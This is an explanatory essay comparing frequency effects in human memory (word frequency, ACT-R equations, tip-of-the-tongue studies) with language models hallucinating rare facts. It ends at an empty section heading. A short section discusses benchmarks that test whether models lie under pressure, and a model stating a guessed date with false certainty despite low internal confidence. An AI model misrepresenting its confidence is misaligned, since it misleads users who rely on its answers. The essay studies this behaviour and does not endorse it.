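# Do frequency effects in human learning predict which facts language models get wrong?

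## What is being compared, and what do the terms mean?

In memory research, a frequency effect is a difference in performance that correlates with how often a person has encountered the item to be remembered. For example, Einstein's birthday appears in encyclopaedias, quiz books and school calendars, and many people can recall that it is 14 March. A stranger's birthday may appear in print only once, in an obituary. Someone who read that obituary last year will probably not remember the date, and will say so.

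We can ask the same two questions of a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and other chatbots. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) draw the same contrast, between famous dates that recur throughout a model's training text and dates that appear in it once. They also asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Kalai's own birthday, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Plausible falsehoods like these are called hallucinations.

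Exposure frequency is how often a person or a model has encountered a word, name or fact. Nobody can count this exactly for a person, and outsiders can seldom count it for a commercial model whose training text is secret, so researchers use proxies such as Wikipedia page views. A rare fact, called a long-tail fact in the machine-learning literature, is one that appears in few documents.

### How a language model learns and answers

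The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it, and adds that models actually work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In its example, a model given the string "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and less to everything else. To produce text, the program picks a token, adds it to the string and computes new probabilities. If the string is a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a good model gives a high probability to "Charles" and, once that has been added, to "Darwin". This procedure doesn't involve looking anything up in a reference work. Some products add a search engine, but a closed-book question is one the model must answer from its parameters alone.

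Parameters are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. A large model has billions of them, and most are weights, which set the strength of the connections between the network's units. In the procedure Jurafsky and Martin describe, the model predicts each next token and the training text itself supplies the right answer. At each position the model assigns probabilities to every possible next token, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.44 gives a penalty of about 0.82, and a probability of 0.9 gives about 0.11. An algorithm then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average penalty. A date that occurs in ten thousand documents therefore contributes to ten thousand such shifts, and the obituary's date contributes to one (or a few, if training passes over the text more than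 once). This is reason to expect some frequency effect in models, but it doesn't settle how large the effect should be, because each fact shares its weights with many others and isn't stored in a separate place that a researcher could inspect.

Chance also affects a model's answers, because most systems sample, which means they draw each token at random in proportion to its probability. A setting called temperature first sharpens or flattens the odds. The same question can therefore get a right answer on one attempt and a wrong one on the next, so researchers who want to know what a model can produce have to ask repeatedly, whereas a person usually gets one try. Even repeated asking can miss an answer. *Knowing Without Naming* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a word with a 10% chance of appearing on any one attempt will fail to appear in 20 attempts about 12% of the time.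 Saying that a model cannot recall a fact always means that it did not do so in a certain number of tries at a certain temperature.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) separates pretraining on raw text, which gives a model its broad base of information, from post-training, which turns the result into a usable product. In post-training, developers show the model questions paired with suitable responses, then reward it for outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify. Post-training can also change how readily a model abstains, meaning that it declines to answer. Many recent models have also learned to generate text for themselves before the final answer, which is called thinking. The generated tokens become part of the text from which the model predicts what follows, so thinking can change which answer is likely.

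### Encoding, recall and recognition

Encoding is storing a fact in a person's memory or in a model's parameters. Recall is producing the stored fact without being shown it, and recognition is picking it out from alternatives. A person can encode a fact but be unable to recall it at a given moment. Koriat (2000) gives the example of someone who cannot remember an acquaintance's name but later recalls it or recognises it in a list.

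Psychologists describe such a name as available but not accessible, using terms from Tulving and Pearlstone's *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words* (1966). They read lists of words to 929 high-school students, giving the name of a category before each word or small group of words, such as "weapons" before "bomb" and "cannon". Half the students then wrote down the words they remembered with the category names in front of them, and the other half did so without the names. With the hardest list, 48 words from 48 categories, the students with category names recalled about 35 words and the others about 16. Both groups had heard the same list under the same conditions, so they must have had similar words in memory when the test began. The students without category names had the missing words in memory but could not retrieve them.

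A student who sees "weapons" could guess "bomb" without remembering it, so Tulving and Pearlstone used norms for the words people associate with each category to check how much guessing mattered. Even for a list where the cues helped much less, lucky guesses would have explained less than a tenth of the advantage.

They deliberately used cues instead of a recognition test. In recall a person must produce the whole item, whereas in recognition they see the item and only have to judge it, so recognising an item does not show that enough was stored to recall it. Failing to recognise an item does not show that too little was stored to recall it, either. In a later experiment that Tulving describes in *When is recall higher than recognition?*, people learned 48 word pairs perfectly and then failed to recognise about a tenth of the second words in a recognition test. Recognition scores are usually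 higher than recall scores, but which is higher depends on the cues present at the test.

No agreed method exists for reading a fact off a model's weights, so Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, define encoding by behaviour. They cut off a Wikipedia passage just before the fact being tested and have the model either complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. The fact counts as encoded if more than half of the gradable responses are right on at least one of these two tasks. To count as known, it must pass the same mark on each of four ordinary questions asked without the passage. Two of these run in the direction of the source text (where did Oasis play their first gig?) and two run in reverse (which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?). A fact that fails both the encoding and the knowledge tests is an encoding failure.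 If a fact is encoded but still not known, even with thinking, it is a recall failure.

The encoding standard is easier to meet than the four-question standard, which affects how to read any numbers based on them. Suppose a model had an 80% chance of passing each test, independently of the others. It would pass at least one of the two encoding tasks 96% of the time but all four questions only 41% of the time, and the gap would look like a large loss of knowledge. In practice, results on the same fact tend to be correlated, so the distortion should be smaller. Calderon and colleagues have a fair defence of the difference, because one successful reproduction is evidence that a fact is stored, while knowledge of it should survive a change of wording. Still, their definition of "recall failure" includes facts that a model gets right under three phrasings out of four.

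Xia and colleagues stay closer to Tulving and Pearlstone by using a cue. They gave the model Qwen2.5-72B a definition of "unilateralism", and it answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts. But it chose the right word from four options, whatever their order. When told that the word began with "u", it answered "unilateralism" in all 20 samples, compared with none of 20 fresh samples without the letter. Xia and colleagues call this case unusually clean, and it is included here only to illustrate what "available but not accessible" could mean for a machine.

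### Internal signals, self-reports and AUROC

Researchers can measure how sure a model is in two ways. They can ask it, which gives a self-report such as "I'm 70% sure" or "I don't know", or they can compute an internal signal from its activations (the values that pass through the network as it runs) or from its output probabilities. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, call the first explicit confidence and the second implicit confidence. Sometimes a single question gives both. For example, a researcher can ask the model whether its own answer is true, then ignore the reply and read the probability of the token "true". The most likely reply is "true" whether that probability is 0.55 or 0.99, but the internal signal is very different.

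Other signals take more work to obtain. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict, from a model's activations, whether its answer will be correct. Another signal is the probability of the answer itself, but *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) points out that a free-text answer has no natural single probability, unlike a multiple-choice option. For example, "14 March" and "March 14th" are the same answer, so the probability is divided between them.

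Psychologists would call all this metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) reports no consensus on what the term means for models, which is a good reason to ask only whether a given signal separates right answers from wrong ones.

The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Here are five invented answers and two invented signals.

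| Answer | Correct? | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 2 | no | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 3 | yes | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| 4 | yes | 0.40 | 0.94 |
| 5 | no | 0.30 | 0.93 |

Pairing each of the three correct answers with each of the two wrong ones gives six pairs. Signal A ranks answer 1 above both wrong answers, but ranks answers 3 and 4 above only answer 5. The correct answer ranks higher in four of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. Signal B puts the answers in the same order, so its AUROC is also 0.67.

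The two signals still differ in calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy, which AUROC does not measure. On a set where 60% of the answers are right, signal A averages 0.62, while signal B averages 0.96 and is badly overconfident. A signal of 0.6 for every answer would match the overall accuracy but be useless for telling which answers to trust.

### Error, overconfidence and dishonesty

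Suppose an obituary misprints a man's birthday as 5 May instead of 4 May, and a model trained on it answers "5 May" no matter how the question is worded. The model is merely mistaken. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) calls this inaccuracy, meaning that the model's belief does not match the truth. A "belief" here is the answer a model gives consistently to neutral questions, those that do not push it towards a falsehood.

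If the model's probabilities are spread over dozens of dates but its output presents one as certain, that confidence is unjustified even if the date happens to be right. This second fault is overconfidence.

Ren and colleagues adopt a definition of lying as stating something one does not believe, with the intention that someone accept it as true. Under this definition, a mistake alone is not evidence of lying. They test for lying by comparing a model's neutral answers with what it writes under pressure, for example when a prompt gives it a reason to misstate a figure. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) likewise scores a wrong answer as ordinary error unless there is separate evidence of an attempt to mislead.

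These definitions are hard to apply to rare facts. A model that gives three different birthdays on three attempts has no consistent answer, so by the standard of Ren and colleagues it has no belief about the date and cannot be lying about it. A guess is not dishonest in itself, either. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) observes that a question may ask an uncertain agent for its best guess or for its degrees of confidence, and that the definition of honesty has to change depending on which is asked. A date offered as a best guess can be honest at 5% confidence. "I am certain it is 15 June" also makes a claim about the model's own state. Whether that claim is dishonest or merely mistaken depends on whether one counts an internal signal of low confidence as something the model believes, and evidence of such a belief is much harder to find than the signal itself.

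"I don't know" can mean that a fact is not stored or that it is stored but can't be recalled at the moment. People often mark the difference by saying that a word is on the tip of their tongue, and an honest model might need a way to do the same.

### From frequency to honesty

To get from human memory to honest machines takes three inferences, and each can fail while the others hold.

The inference is that exposure frequency predicts which facts a model gets wrong, as it predicts which ones a person forgets. Even if this is true, the reasons could differ between models and people, and a model's errors on rare facts could be encoding failures or recall failures.

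Whether models fail on the same kinds of facts as people is a separate question from whether their uncertainty is readable, meaning that they carry some usable sign of what they know. A person who cannot recall an answer may still have a feeling of knowing, a sense that they know it or would recognise it. A model could fail on the same facts without having any comparable way to detect the failure, or it could carry an excellent sign that has no human counterpart.

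The last inference is that a model whose uncertainty can be measured will also report it honestly. A signal with a high AUROC is useful to whoever computes it, but the model is honest about what it does not know only if that signal governs the words it produces. Learning to predict the next token does not guarantee this. A researcher with a probe could see that the obituary birthday is a guess while the user reads a date stated with confidence.

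## How does frequency of exposure affect what people remember?

Most of the evidence on exposure frequency concerns single words, because psychologists can count how often a word occurs in a large sample of text and then test people on thousands of words. In lexical decision, a common test, people decide whether a string of letters is a word. In naming, they read a word aloud or say what a picture shows. People respond faster to common words than to rare ones in both tests. Brysbaert, Mandera and Keuleers (2018), in *The word frequency effect in word processing*, trace the finding to Preston (1935), who also noticed that the effect was larger in university students with small vocabularies.

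Modern estimates of the frequency effect come from very large datasets such as the English Lexicon Project (Balota and colleagues, 2007), which contains naming and lexical-decision times for 40,000 English words. Brysbaert and colleagues report that frequency typically explains 30 to 40% of the variance in speed and accuracy in data of this kind. *Frequency effects in linear discriminative learning* (2024) reports that frequency explains far more of the variation in lexical-decision times than measures such as word length do, but that it matters less when people read words aloud.

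Frequency affects how easily people retrieve something from memory, as well as whether they store it at all. Most adults know both "market" and the less common word "gloom", so if they take longer to accept "gloom" as a word, it must be harder to retrieve.

### The shape of the effect

The effect is roughly logarithmic, so going from 1 to 2 occurrences per million words speeds people up about as much as going from 100 to 200. One more occurrence per million therefore matters much more for a rare word than for a common one. Brysbaert and colleagues report that more than half of the effect lies below one occurrence per million, which researchers used to treat as the bottom of the scale. In one 50-million-word collection of film and television subtitles, 56,000 of the 74,000 distinct words fall in that range.

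The logarithmic rule doesn't hold at either end of the frequency range. People respond about equally fast to all very common words, and frequency can't speed up the response to a word that someone has never learned. The range where frequency matters most depends on a person's vocabulary. For people with small vocabularies, Brysbaert and colleagues find an effect only above about 10 occurrences per million, because they don't know most of the rarer words. For people with large vocabularies, the effect is clearest between 0.1 and 10 per million.

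Some word counts reflect what people have read and heard much better than others. Counts from subtitles, blogs and social media explain over 10 percentage points more of the variance than the counts Kucera and Francis compiled from print in 1967. For older participants, counts from books sometimes work better.

### Age, variety of contexts and other correlates

Common words also tend to be short, and people tend to learn them early and meet them in many settings. Brysbaert and colleagues estimate that frequency alone explains about 5 to 10% of the variance after controlling for such variables. The effect is still reliable, but it is much smaller than the 30 to 40% found without those controls. The drop doesn't prove that the other variables cause the rest, because a regression can't determine how much each overlapping predictor contributes to the variance they explain jointly.

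The age at which a person learns a word, called age of acquisition, has an effect separate from that of frequency. *Adding volition to word processing* (2026) explains this by noting that the first items an artificial neural network learns can change it more than later items, which it has to absorb while preserving what it already stores. The article treats frequency as ordinary practice. On this account, two words that a person has encountered equally often can differ in accessibility because the person learned one earlier.

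The effect of varied contexts is harder to separate from that of frequency. Adelman, Brown and Quesada argued in 2006 that contextual diversity, the number of different texts in which a word appears, predicts performance better than the word's total number of occurrences. *Effects of semantic diversity and word frequency on single word processing* (Chapman and Martin, 2022) reviews studies in which contextual diversity explained 1 to 4% more variance than frequency, and frequency often had no independent effect. But the two counts correlate above 0.95. Contextual diversity may simply be a better measure of frequency, since it counts a character's name once even if the name occurs 500 times in one novel.

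A high document count doesn't guarantee variety, either, since "tax" could appear in thousands of documents that all discuss finance. Chapman and Martin therefore used semantic diversity, a measure of how much the contexts of a word differ in meaning, and tested it in five large databases covering tasks such as picture naming and word repetition. Frequency and semantic diversity had consistently distinct effects. Semantic diversity usually helped performance but sometimes hurt it, whereas high frequency almost always helps in such tasks. I would put more weight on this result than on the comparison between two nearly identical counts.

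These measures still don't fully account for some words. People rarely talk about ladles or hinges but know the words well. They can work out what "screenshot" means from its parts. They seem to remember some words for life after one encounter, such as "unicorn" from a children's film, but easily forget others, such as "kestrel" and "cinch". Brysbaert and colleagues take this as a challenge to the idea that every encounter matters equally.

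### Names in the news

People learn the names of most foreign cities from the media, so press coverage offers a rough measure of exposure. In *Models of Ecological Rationality*, Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2002) counted the *Chicago Tribune* articles that mentioned each of the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants between January 1985 and July 1997. They then asked 67 Chicago residents which of the cities they had heard of. The share of residents who recognised a city correlated 0.79 with its number of articles and only 0.60 with its population. Essen and Dortmund, for example, are large but got little coverage in Chicago, and their recognition rates were low. When 30 students in Salzburg were asked about American cities, recognition correlated 0.86 with the number of articles in the German newspaper *Die Zeit* and 0.66 with population.

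These correlations don't show that reading the articles caused the recognition, since few residents can have read them all and other media cover the same cities. An experiment in the same paper gives some causal evidence. Goldstein and Gigerenzer tested 16 people in Munich once a week for four weeks, showing them pairs of American cities and asking which was larger. In the last session, some pairs matched a name people had first seen in earlier sessions with one that was new to them. People chose the repeated name 74.3% of the time, although the sessions had told them nothing about the city's size. Exposure had made the name familiar, and people took familiarity as a sign of size. Their accuracy on questions repeated from the first week fell from 74.8% to 71.3%.

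People can also recognise a name without knowing any facts about the person. Goldstein and Gigerenzer describe R.F.R., a policeman with severe amnesia who had trouble identifying even his wife and mother. Shown pairs of photographs, each with one famous face, he picked out the famous people as accurately as healthy people did, but had difficulty recalling anything about them. How often the press mentions someone is therefore better evidence of whether people will recognise the name than of whether they can recall the person's birthday.

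### Repetition, recency and rational analysis

Word counts and newspaper counts describe exposure that no experimenter controlled, so they can't isolate the effect of repetition. In the nineteenth century, Hermann Ebbinghaus controlled repetition by memorizing lists of nonsense syllables, which he had no earlier reason to know. He relearned lists of 36 syllables on successive days. *Reflections of the Environment in Memory* (Anderson and Schooler, 1991) fitted a curve to his results, which shows that he needed over 50 trials on the first day and about five on the sixth.

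Ebbinghaus also measured forgetting by how much effort he saved when he relearned a list after a delay. He forgot quickly at first and then very slowly, with savings of 58% after 20 minutes and about 21% after 31 days. Anderson and Schooler show that a power function fits these data well. Savings are proportional to the delay raised to the power −0.126, so every tenfold increase in delay reduces them by about a quarter.

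Frequency and recency are easy to confuse outside the laboratory, because a person who meets a word often has usually met it recently. Hellyer separated them in 1962 by showing people three consonants between one and eight times and testing them 3 to 27 seconds later. When Anderson and Schooler plotted the results as the logarithm of the odds of recall, repetition and delay had roughly additive effects, meaning that extra presentations multiplied the odds by about the same factor whether the test came early or late.

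Anderson and Schooler propose that memory follows these patterns because the world does. In their approach, called rational analysis, researchers work out what an ideal system would do in its environment and then compare people with it. No memory system can keep everything equally accessible, so an ideal one would favour the items a person is most likely to need. The chance that someone needs a particular memory now is its need probability, p. If considering a memory takes effort C and successfully retrieving it brings a benefit G, the search should stop once C exceeds pG. For example, if C is 1 and G is 50, memories with a need probability under 2% are not worth considering.

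To estimate need probabilities, they used three records of the demands an environment makes on memory: words in *New York Times* headlines over 730 days, words in parents' speech to children, and the senders of Anderson's email. They examined how an item's history over 100 days (or 100 utterances, for speech) predicted whether it would appear on the next day (or in the next utterance).

- A headline word's chance of appearing on day 101 matched the proportion of the previous 100 days on which it had appeared. "Reagan" had appeared on 52 of them in one such period. In parents' speech the chance was 0.76 times the past proportion, and in the mail it was 0.9 times.
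- The odds of a reappearance fell as a power function of the time since the last one, with exponents between 0.73 and 0.83.
- For items that had occurred exactly twice, the best spacing depended on how long ago the last occurrence was. After a short gap, two occurrences close together predicted a return better. After a long gap, two widely spaced occurrences did.

The last pattern resembles the spacing effect in human memory. Glenberg found in 1976 that people tested soon after studying an item for the second time recalled it better if they had studied it twice in close succession, while people tested much later recalled it better if the two times were far apart.

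The curves for the environment have the same form as those for memory, but their exponents differ greatly from Ebbinghaus's 0.126. Anderson and Schooler don't require the exponents to agree, which makes the theory easier to satisfy. They believe the environment explains the structure of memory but concede that a reader could still call the correspondence accidental. They also commit to no particular retrieval mechanism. If they are right, a frequency effect is a sign that a system has adapted to which items recur, and very different systems could do that. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, accordingly see a conceptual link between this theory and training a language model to predict the next token. A frequency effect in both people and models would then be weak evidence that they store or retrieve facts in the same way.

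### The ACT-R equations

ACT-R is a computational theory of human thought that turns rational analysis into quantitative predictions. It represents each stored fact as a chunk with a level of activation, which determines how likely and how quickly a person is to retrieve it. The part of activation that depends on past exposure is the base level, B:

B = ln(t₁^(−d) + t₂^(−d) + … + tₙ^(−d))

Here n is the number of exposures, each t is the time since one of them, and d is the rate of decay, usually 0.5. Each exposure raises activation, but by less as it gets older. If we measure time in days, one encounter yesterday contributes 1 and one encounter 100 days ago contributes 0.1. Ten encounters 100 days ago therefore give the same activation as one yesterday, so a larger number of exposures can make up for their age.

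The probability of recall is

P = 1 / (1 + exp((τ − B)/s))

where τ is the retrieval threshold and s measures how much activation fluctuates from moment to moment. When B equals τ, recall succeeds half the time. A fact below the threshold can still come to mind on a lucky occasion, and one above it can fail.

Suppose a person has encountered one fact 4 times and another 100 times, and for each encounter with the rarer fact, there were 25 with the more common one equally long ago. The sum inside the logarithm is then 25 times as large for the more common fact, so its activation is higher by ln 25, or about 3.2. If the rarer fact's activation is exactly at the threshold and s is 1, the person recalls the rarer fact 50% of the time and the more common one about 96% of the time. The table extends the example to other numbers of exposures with the same mix of ages.

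| Exposures | Activation relative to threshold | Recall if s = 1 | Recall if s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.4 | 20% | 6% |
| 4 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 1.6 | 83% | 96% |
| 100 | 3.2 | 96% | 99.8% |
| 500 | 4.8 | 99% | almost 100% |

Each fivefold increase in exposures adds 1.6 to activation. When s is 1, this raises recall by 33 percentage points between 4 and 20 exposures, but by only 3 between 100 and 500. Together, the logarithm and the S-shaped recall curve make recall rise steeply in the middle of the frequency range and change little at either end, much like the word data. Setting s to 1 also predicts better recall of rare facts than lower values would. The settings page of an online simulator, *Run ACT-R Simulation*, recommends values between 0.2 and 0.8, and lower values make the change from forgetting to recall more abrupt.

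With one fixed d, the base-level formula cannot produce the full spacing effect, because moving the first of two exposures further into the past always lowers B. Anderson and Schooler dealt with this by letting a repetition decay faster when it comes soon after the previous exposure. The formula for P also doesn't give the chance of a wrong answer. It gives the chance that the fact doesn't come to mind, 1 − P, but doesn't predict whether someone who recalls nothing will guess or say "I don't know".

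Link, Marewski and Schooler (2016), in *An Ecological Model of Memory and Inferences*, applied the theory to facts. They asked 128 participants in Lausanne whether they had ever heard that a given European city had a given feature, such as an airport or a university. They estimated activation from the logarithm of the number of Wikipedia pages that mentioned both the city and the feature, adjusted for how often each appeared overall. After fitting the model to these answers, they used it unchanged to predict the answers of 73 new participants. Predicted and actual rates of "yes" correlated at 0.72 across 616 city-feature pairs, and the rates rose along the S-shaped curve that the recall equation predicts.

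A correlation of 0.72 leaves about half of the variance unexplained. Predictions of response times were much weaker, at 0.34. The test also measured whether people believed they had heard a fact, and someone who assumes that every capital has an airport could say "yes" without remembering anything about that particular capital. Link and colleagues dropped Swiss cities because their participants knew these from personal experience, which Wikipedia reflects poorly. Still, this is direct evidence that the log-frequency rule applies to associations between a subject and an attribute as well as to words.

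### When frequency hurts

In many list experiments, people study a series of words and later say whether each test word was on the list. Brysbaert and colleagues note that people recognize rare words better than common ones in this test, although they recall them worse. Participants already know that "house" is a word and only have to judge whether it was on the list. One explanation draws on what Cao and colleagues call context-noise models, in which recognition errors come mainly from the other contexts where a person has met an item. Someone who has met "house" in thousands of other contexts is more likely to confuse one of them with the list than they would be for a rare word like "kestrel". The rare-word advantage therefore concerns memory for a particular occasion, and it gives no reason to expect people to know rare facts better.

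The fan effect is a more serious complication for facts. Anderson found in the 1970s that the more facts people have learned about a concept, the longer they take to retrieve any one of them. In a typical experiment, participants learn sentences such as "The doctor is in the bank" and then have to distinguish them from new sentences that recombine the same people and places. The fan of "doctor" is the number of learned sentences that mention the doctor.

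ACT-R explains this by adding activation from the cues in the question to the fact's base-level activation. Each cue contributes in proportion to its associative strength with the fact, which falls with the logarithm of the cue's fan. Suppose "doctor" and "bank" each supply half of the activation from the question, and the doctor appears in four sentences instead of one. The associative strength from "doctor" drops by ln 4, about 1.4, so the fact's activation drops by half that, about 0.7. Under ACT-R's equation, this doubles the retrieval time, but the time to read the question and press a key stays the same.

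Slower retrieval does not always mean lower accuracy. In a 2012 experiment that Cao and colleagues describe, Schneider and Anderson varied how long participants had to retrieve an answer. Accuracy rose more slowly for sentences with a higher fan but reached the same final level. In older data from Wickelgren and Corbett, final accuracy was also lower at higher fan, so it is not settled whether fan affects final accuracy or only speed.

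Because of the fan effect, it is important to count exposures to the fact itself rather than to its subject. A person may have read Einstein's name thousands of times but his birthday only a dozen times. Those dozen encounters determine the birthday's base-level activation, and the many other facts the person has learned about Einstein make his name a weaker cue for it.

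## What happens when a word is on the tip of the tongue?

In the ACT-R equations, a fact just below the retrieval threshold and a fact the person never learned both count as not recalled, but people experience these failures differently. Asked who won the women's 100 metres at the 1988 Olympics, one person has no idea. Another can't say the name but is sure of knowing it and feels that it is about to come, which is called a tip-of-the-tongue state. Alan Brown (1991), in *A Review of the Tip-of-the-Tongue Experience*, concluded from diary studies that younger adults have one or two of these states a week and older adults two to four. Most involve proper names, perhaps partly because a name has no substitute, whereas someone stuck on "acrimonious" can say "caustic" and stop searching.

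A person with a word on the tip of their tongue seems to have detected their own recall failure. They report that the word is in memory but they can't retrieve it. Whether this description is right depends on how much of the word they really have in memory, why the rest is missing, and what makes them so sure.

### Brown and McNeill's experiment

Roger Brown and David McNeill, psychologists at Harvard, began by noting their own memory lapses. One of them couldn't remember the name of the street where a relative lived. He thought of Congress, Corinth and Concord, then looked up the address and found it was Cornish. All four names begin with "Co" and have two syllables, with the stress on the first. Such anecdotes prove little, because some resemblance will occur by chance. In 1966, Brown and McNeill therefore described a way to produce the tip-of-the-tongue state on purpose, in *The "Tip of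 the Tongue" Phenomenon*.

The experimenters read out definitions of 49 words to 56 students. The words, which included "sampan", "nepotism" and "ambergris", each occurred less than once per million words of text but at least once per four million. Students who knew the word, or had no idea, waited. Those in a tip-of-the-tongue state raised their hands and guessed the number of syllables and the first letter. They also wrote down any other words that came to mind, separating those that sounded like the missing word from those that resembled it in meaning. The experimenters then read out the answer, and the students marked whether it was the word they had been looking for.

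Students reported 360 tip-of-the-tongue states, about 13% of the 2,744 possible occasions. In 233 of these, the student either recalled the word unaided or accepted the one the experimenters read out, so Brown and McNeill could check the student's guesses against it.

- Students guessed the first letter correctly 57% of the time.
- They got the number of syllables right about 60% of the time. They did best with words of two or three syllables and were right only about a quarter of the time with longer ones.
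- Of the 224 similar-sounding words they wrote down, 49% began with the right letter, compared with 8% of the 95 words that were similar in meaning. For "sampan" the first group included "Saipan" and "sarong", and the second included "barge" and "houseboat".
- The similar-sounding words matched the missing word more often at the beginning and end than in the middle.
- Students who went on to recall the word themselves had guessed its first letter correctly 62% of the time. Those who only recognised it when they heard it had managed 42%.

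Brown and McNeill explained these results by comparing memory to a deck of cards, each with a definition and a word on it. For "sextant", a student might find a card with a good definition but only the word's first and last letters, S and T. Those letters would then bring up other cards, such as "secant" and "sextet", which the student would reject because their definitions don't fit.

This leaves open whether the middle letters are missing from the card, which would be a partial encoding failure, or too faint to read, which would be a recall failure. Brown and McNeill noted that a student who had stored only the outer letters should accept a made-up word like "saktint" if an experimenter offered it as the answer, but they didn't test this. They still favoured the faint-letter explanation, because in about 41% of the 233 cases students recalled the whole word without help, which they could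 not have done if its middle letters had never been stored.

### How much of the word do people have?

Brown and McNeill never asked students who did not know a word to guess its first letter, so the experiment had no control condition. Some guesses will be right through luck or general knowledge. For example, many words begin with S, and medical terms are more likely than animal names to have four syllables.

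In Koriat and Lieblich's *What does a person in a "TOT" state know ...* (1974), as Alan Brown reports the results, people in tip-of-the-tongue states guessed the first letter correctly 71% of the time, compared with 10% for people who said they didn't know the word. The figures were 69% and 17% for the last letter, and 80% and 38% for the number of syllables. Because people who didn't know the word still did fairly well on syllables, a good part of the success there must come from educated guessing. The advantage for the first letter is harder to explain by guessing.

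Later work has cast some doubt on even this advantage. Cleary and Schwartz (2025), in *Introduction and History of Research on Tip-of-the-Tongue States*, describe a 2023 study by Huebert and colleagues that separated how many guesses people offer from how good the guesses are. Participants produced more candidates in tip-of-the-tongue states than in other retrieval failures, but each candidate was no more likely to be correct. More guessing can raise accuracy when it is measured across all failures. For example, if people offered a first letter in 60 of 100 tip-of-the-tongue states and got 15 right, but offered one in only 20 of 100 other failures and got 5 right, their accuracy across all failures would be 15% in tip-of-the-tongue states and 5% otherwise. As a share of the guesses they made, it would be 25% in both.

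That is a serious objection to studies in which guessing was optional. It applies less clearly to Koriat and Lieblich, who asked people to guess in both states. Other evidence doesn't depend on guesses. In a 1987 experiment by Yaniv and Meyer, which Alan Brown describes, people in a tip-of-the-tongue state were faster to accept the missing word as a real word than to accept a control word, although they had just failed to produce it. Another experiment did not find this effect, but it tested people 5 to 10 minutes later, when the effect could have worn off.

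What people report may also depend on what researchers ask for. *What Do We Know When We Forget* (2014) proposes that the partial information people retrieve depends largely on their goal when they got stuck. Brown and McNeill had told their students that related words "do almost always come to mind", and many later experimenters copied the instruction. It is safer to conclude that people in this state often know some of the word's form than to estimate what percentage of it they know.

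### From meaning to sound

Most theories of speech divide retrieving a word into two steps. As *Phonological Interlopers Tend to Repeat When Tip-of-the-Tongue States Repeat* explains, a speaker first goes from a concept to a lemma, an entry for a particular word that includes its grammar but not its sound. The speaker then goes from the lemma to the sounds. On this account, a speaker in a tip-of-the-tongue state has found the lemma but can't get all of the sounds.

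Burke and colleagues proposed in 1991 that a word gets stuck on the tip of the tongue because the links from the word to its sounds have become weak, which they called a transmission deficit. Rastle and Burke (1996), in *Priming the Tip of the Tongue*, described this idea as a network with separate units for meanings, words and sounds. A question asking for the word for a phrase that reads the same in both directions excites units for those features of meaning, and they excite the unit for the word "palindrome". Once that unit becomes active, the person feels that they know the word. To say it, they also need the units for its sounds, including one for the syllable "pal", which "palisade" shares. If the links are weak, too little excitation reaches some of these units and the person gets stuck. If a few do become active, the person may still report a first letter or syllable.

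Rare use, a long time since the last use, and old age all weaken the links in this theory. The first two also lower a fact's activation in ACT-R. Unlike ACT-R, Burke and colleagues specify which link weakens, so they predict that a person can know exactly which word they want and still be unable to say it. The ACT-R equation for recall does not predict this.

Barry, Ferrer and colleagues (2025), in *Mnemonic factors associated with the tip-of-the-tongue phenomenon*, looked for these effects by showing 80 adults aged 18 to 35 pictures of famous faces and places. For each name they knew or had on the tip of their tongue, participants estimated how often they had retrieved it, when they last retrieved it, and how old they were when they learned it. Each step up a five-step frequency scale cut the odds of a tip-of-the-tongue state, as opposed to successful recall, by about a third. Each step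 back in time to the last retrieval raised those odds by about half. Participants also had more trouble with names they had learned later in life. But these measures are participants' own estimates, and someone who has just failed to produce a name could easily conclude that they seldom use it.

Rastle and Burke manipulated recent use directly. In their first experiment, 30 students and 30 older adults read 45 words aloud and rated how hard each was to pronounce. After a ten-minute vocabulary test, they answered 90 general-knowledge questions, half of which had those words as answers. One question asked for the two-piece nylon fastener whose pieces stick to each other (Velcro). Reading the answer aloud beforehand cut tip-of-the-tongue states by almost half in both age groups. Some of the drop could have come from people answering more questions correctly, which left them fewer chances to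 get stuck. But the states also became rarer as a share of the questions people failed to answer, falling from 10.8% to 6.8% among students and from 26.1% to 20.4% among older adults.

The second experiment was meant to show that sound matters more than meaning. Before the questions, participants rated how pleasant some words were, counted the syllables in others and counted the capital letters in the rest. Rating pleasantness, which makes people think about meaning, led to the most correct answers, but it reduced tip-of-the-tongue states no more than counting capitals did. Older adults had fewer of these states after all three tasks than a group that had seen no words beforehand. This would be expected if silently reading a word is enough to strengthen its links to sound.

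Students in the same experiment showed no reduction. Rastle and Burke suspect the students noticed that every answer had appeared in the earlier task. A student who couldn't think of an answer might then report a tip-of-the-tongue state because they felt they must know a word they had just seen. This explanation is plausible, and some students said as much, but Rastle and Burke arrived at it after seeing the results.

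Evidence on ageing also points to the link between a word and its sounds. In two experiments, *Aging Effects on Phonological and Semantic Priming in the Tip-of-the-Tongue* found that older adults failed to retrieve sounds more often than young adults did. Cues related in sound helped with retrieving them, but cues related in meaning did not. For older adults, a cue that shared the whole first name helped more than one that shared only its first syllable.

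### Do similar-sounding words get in the way?

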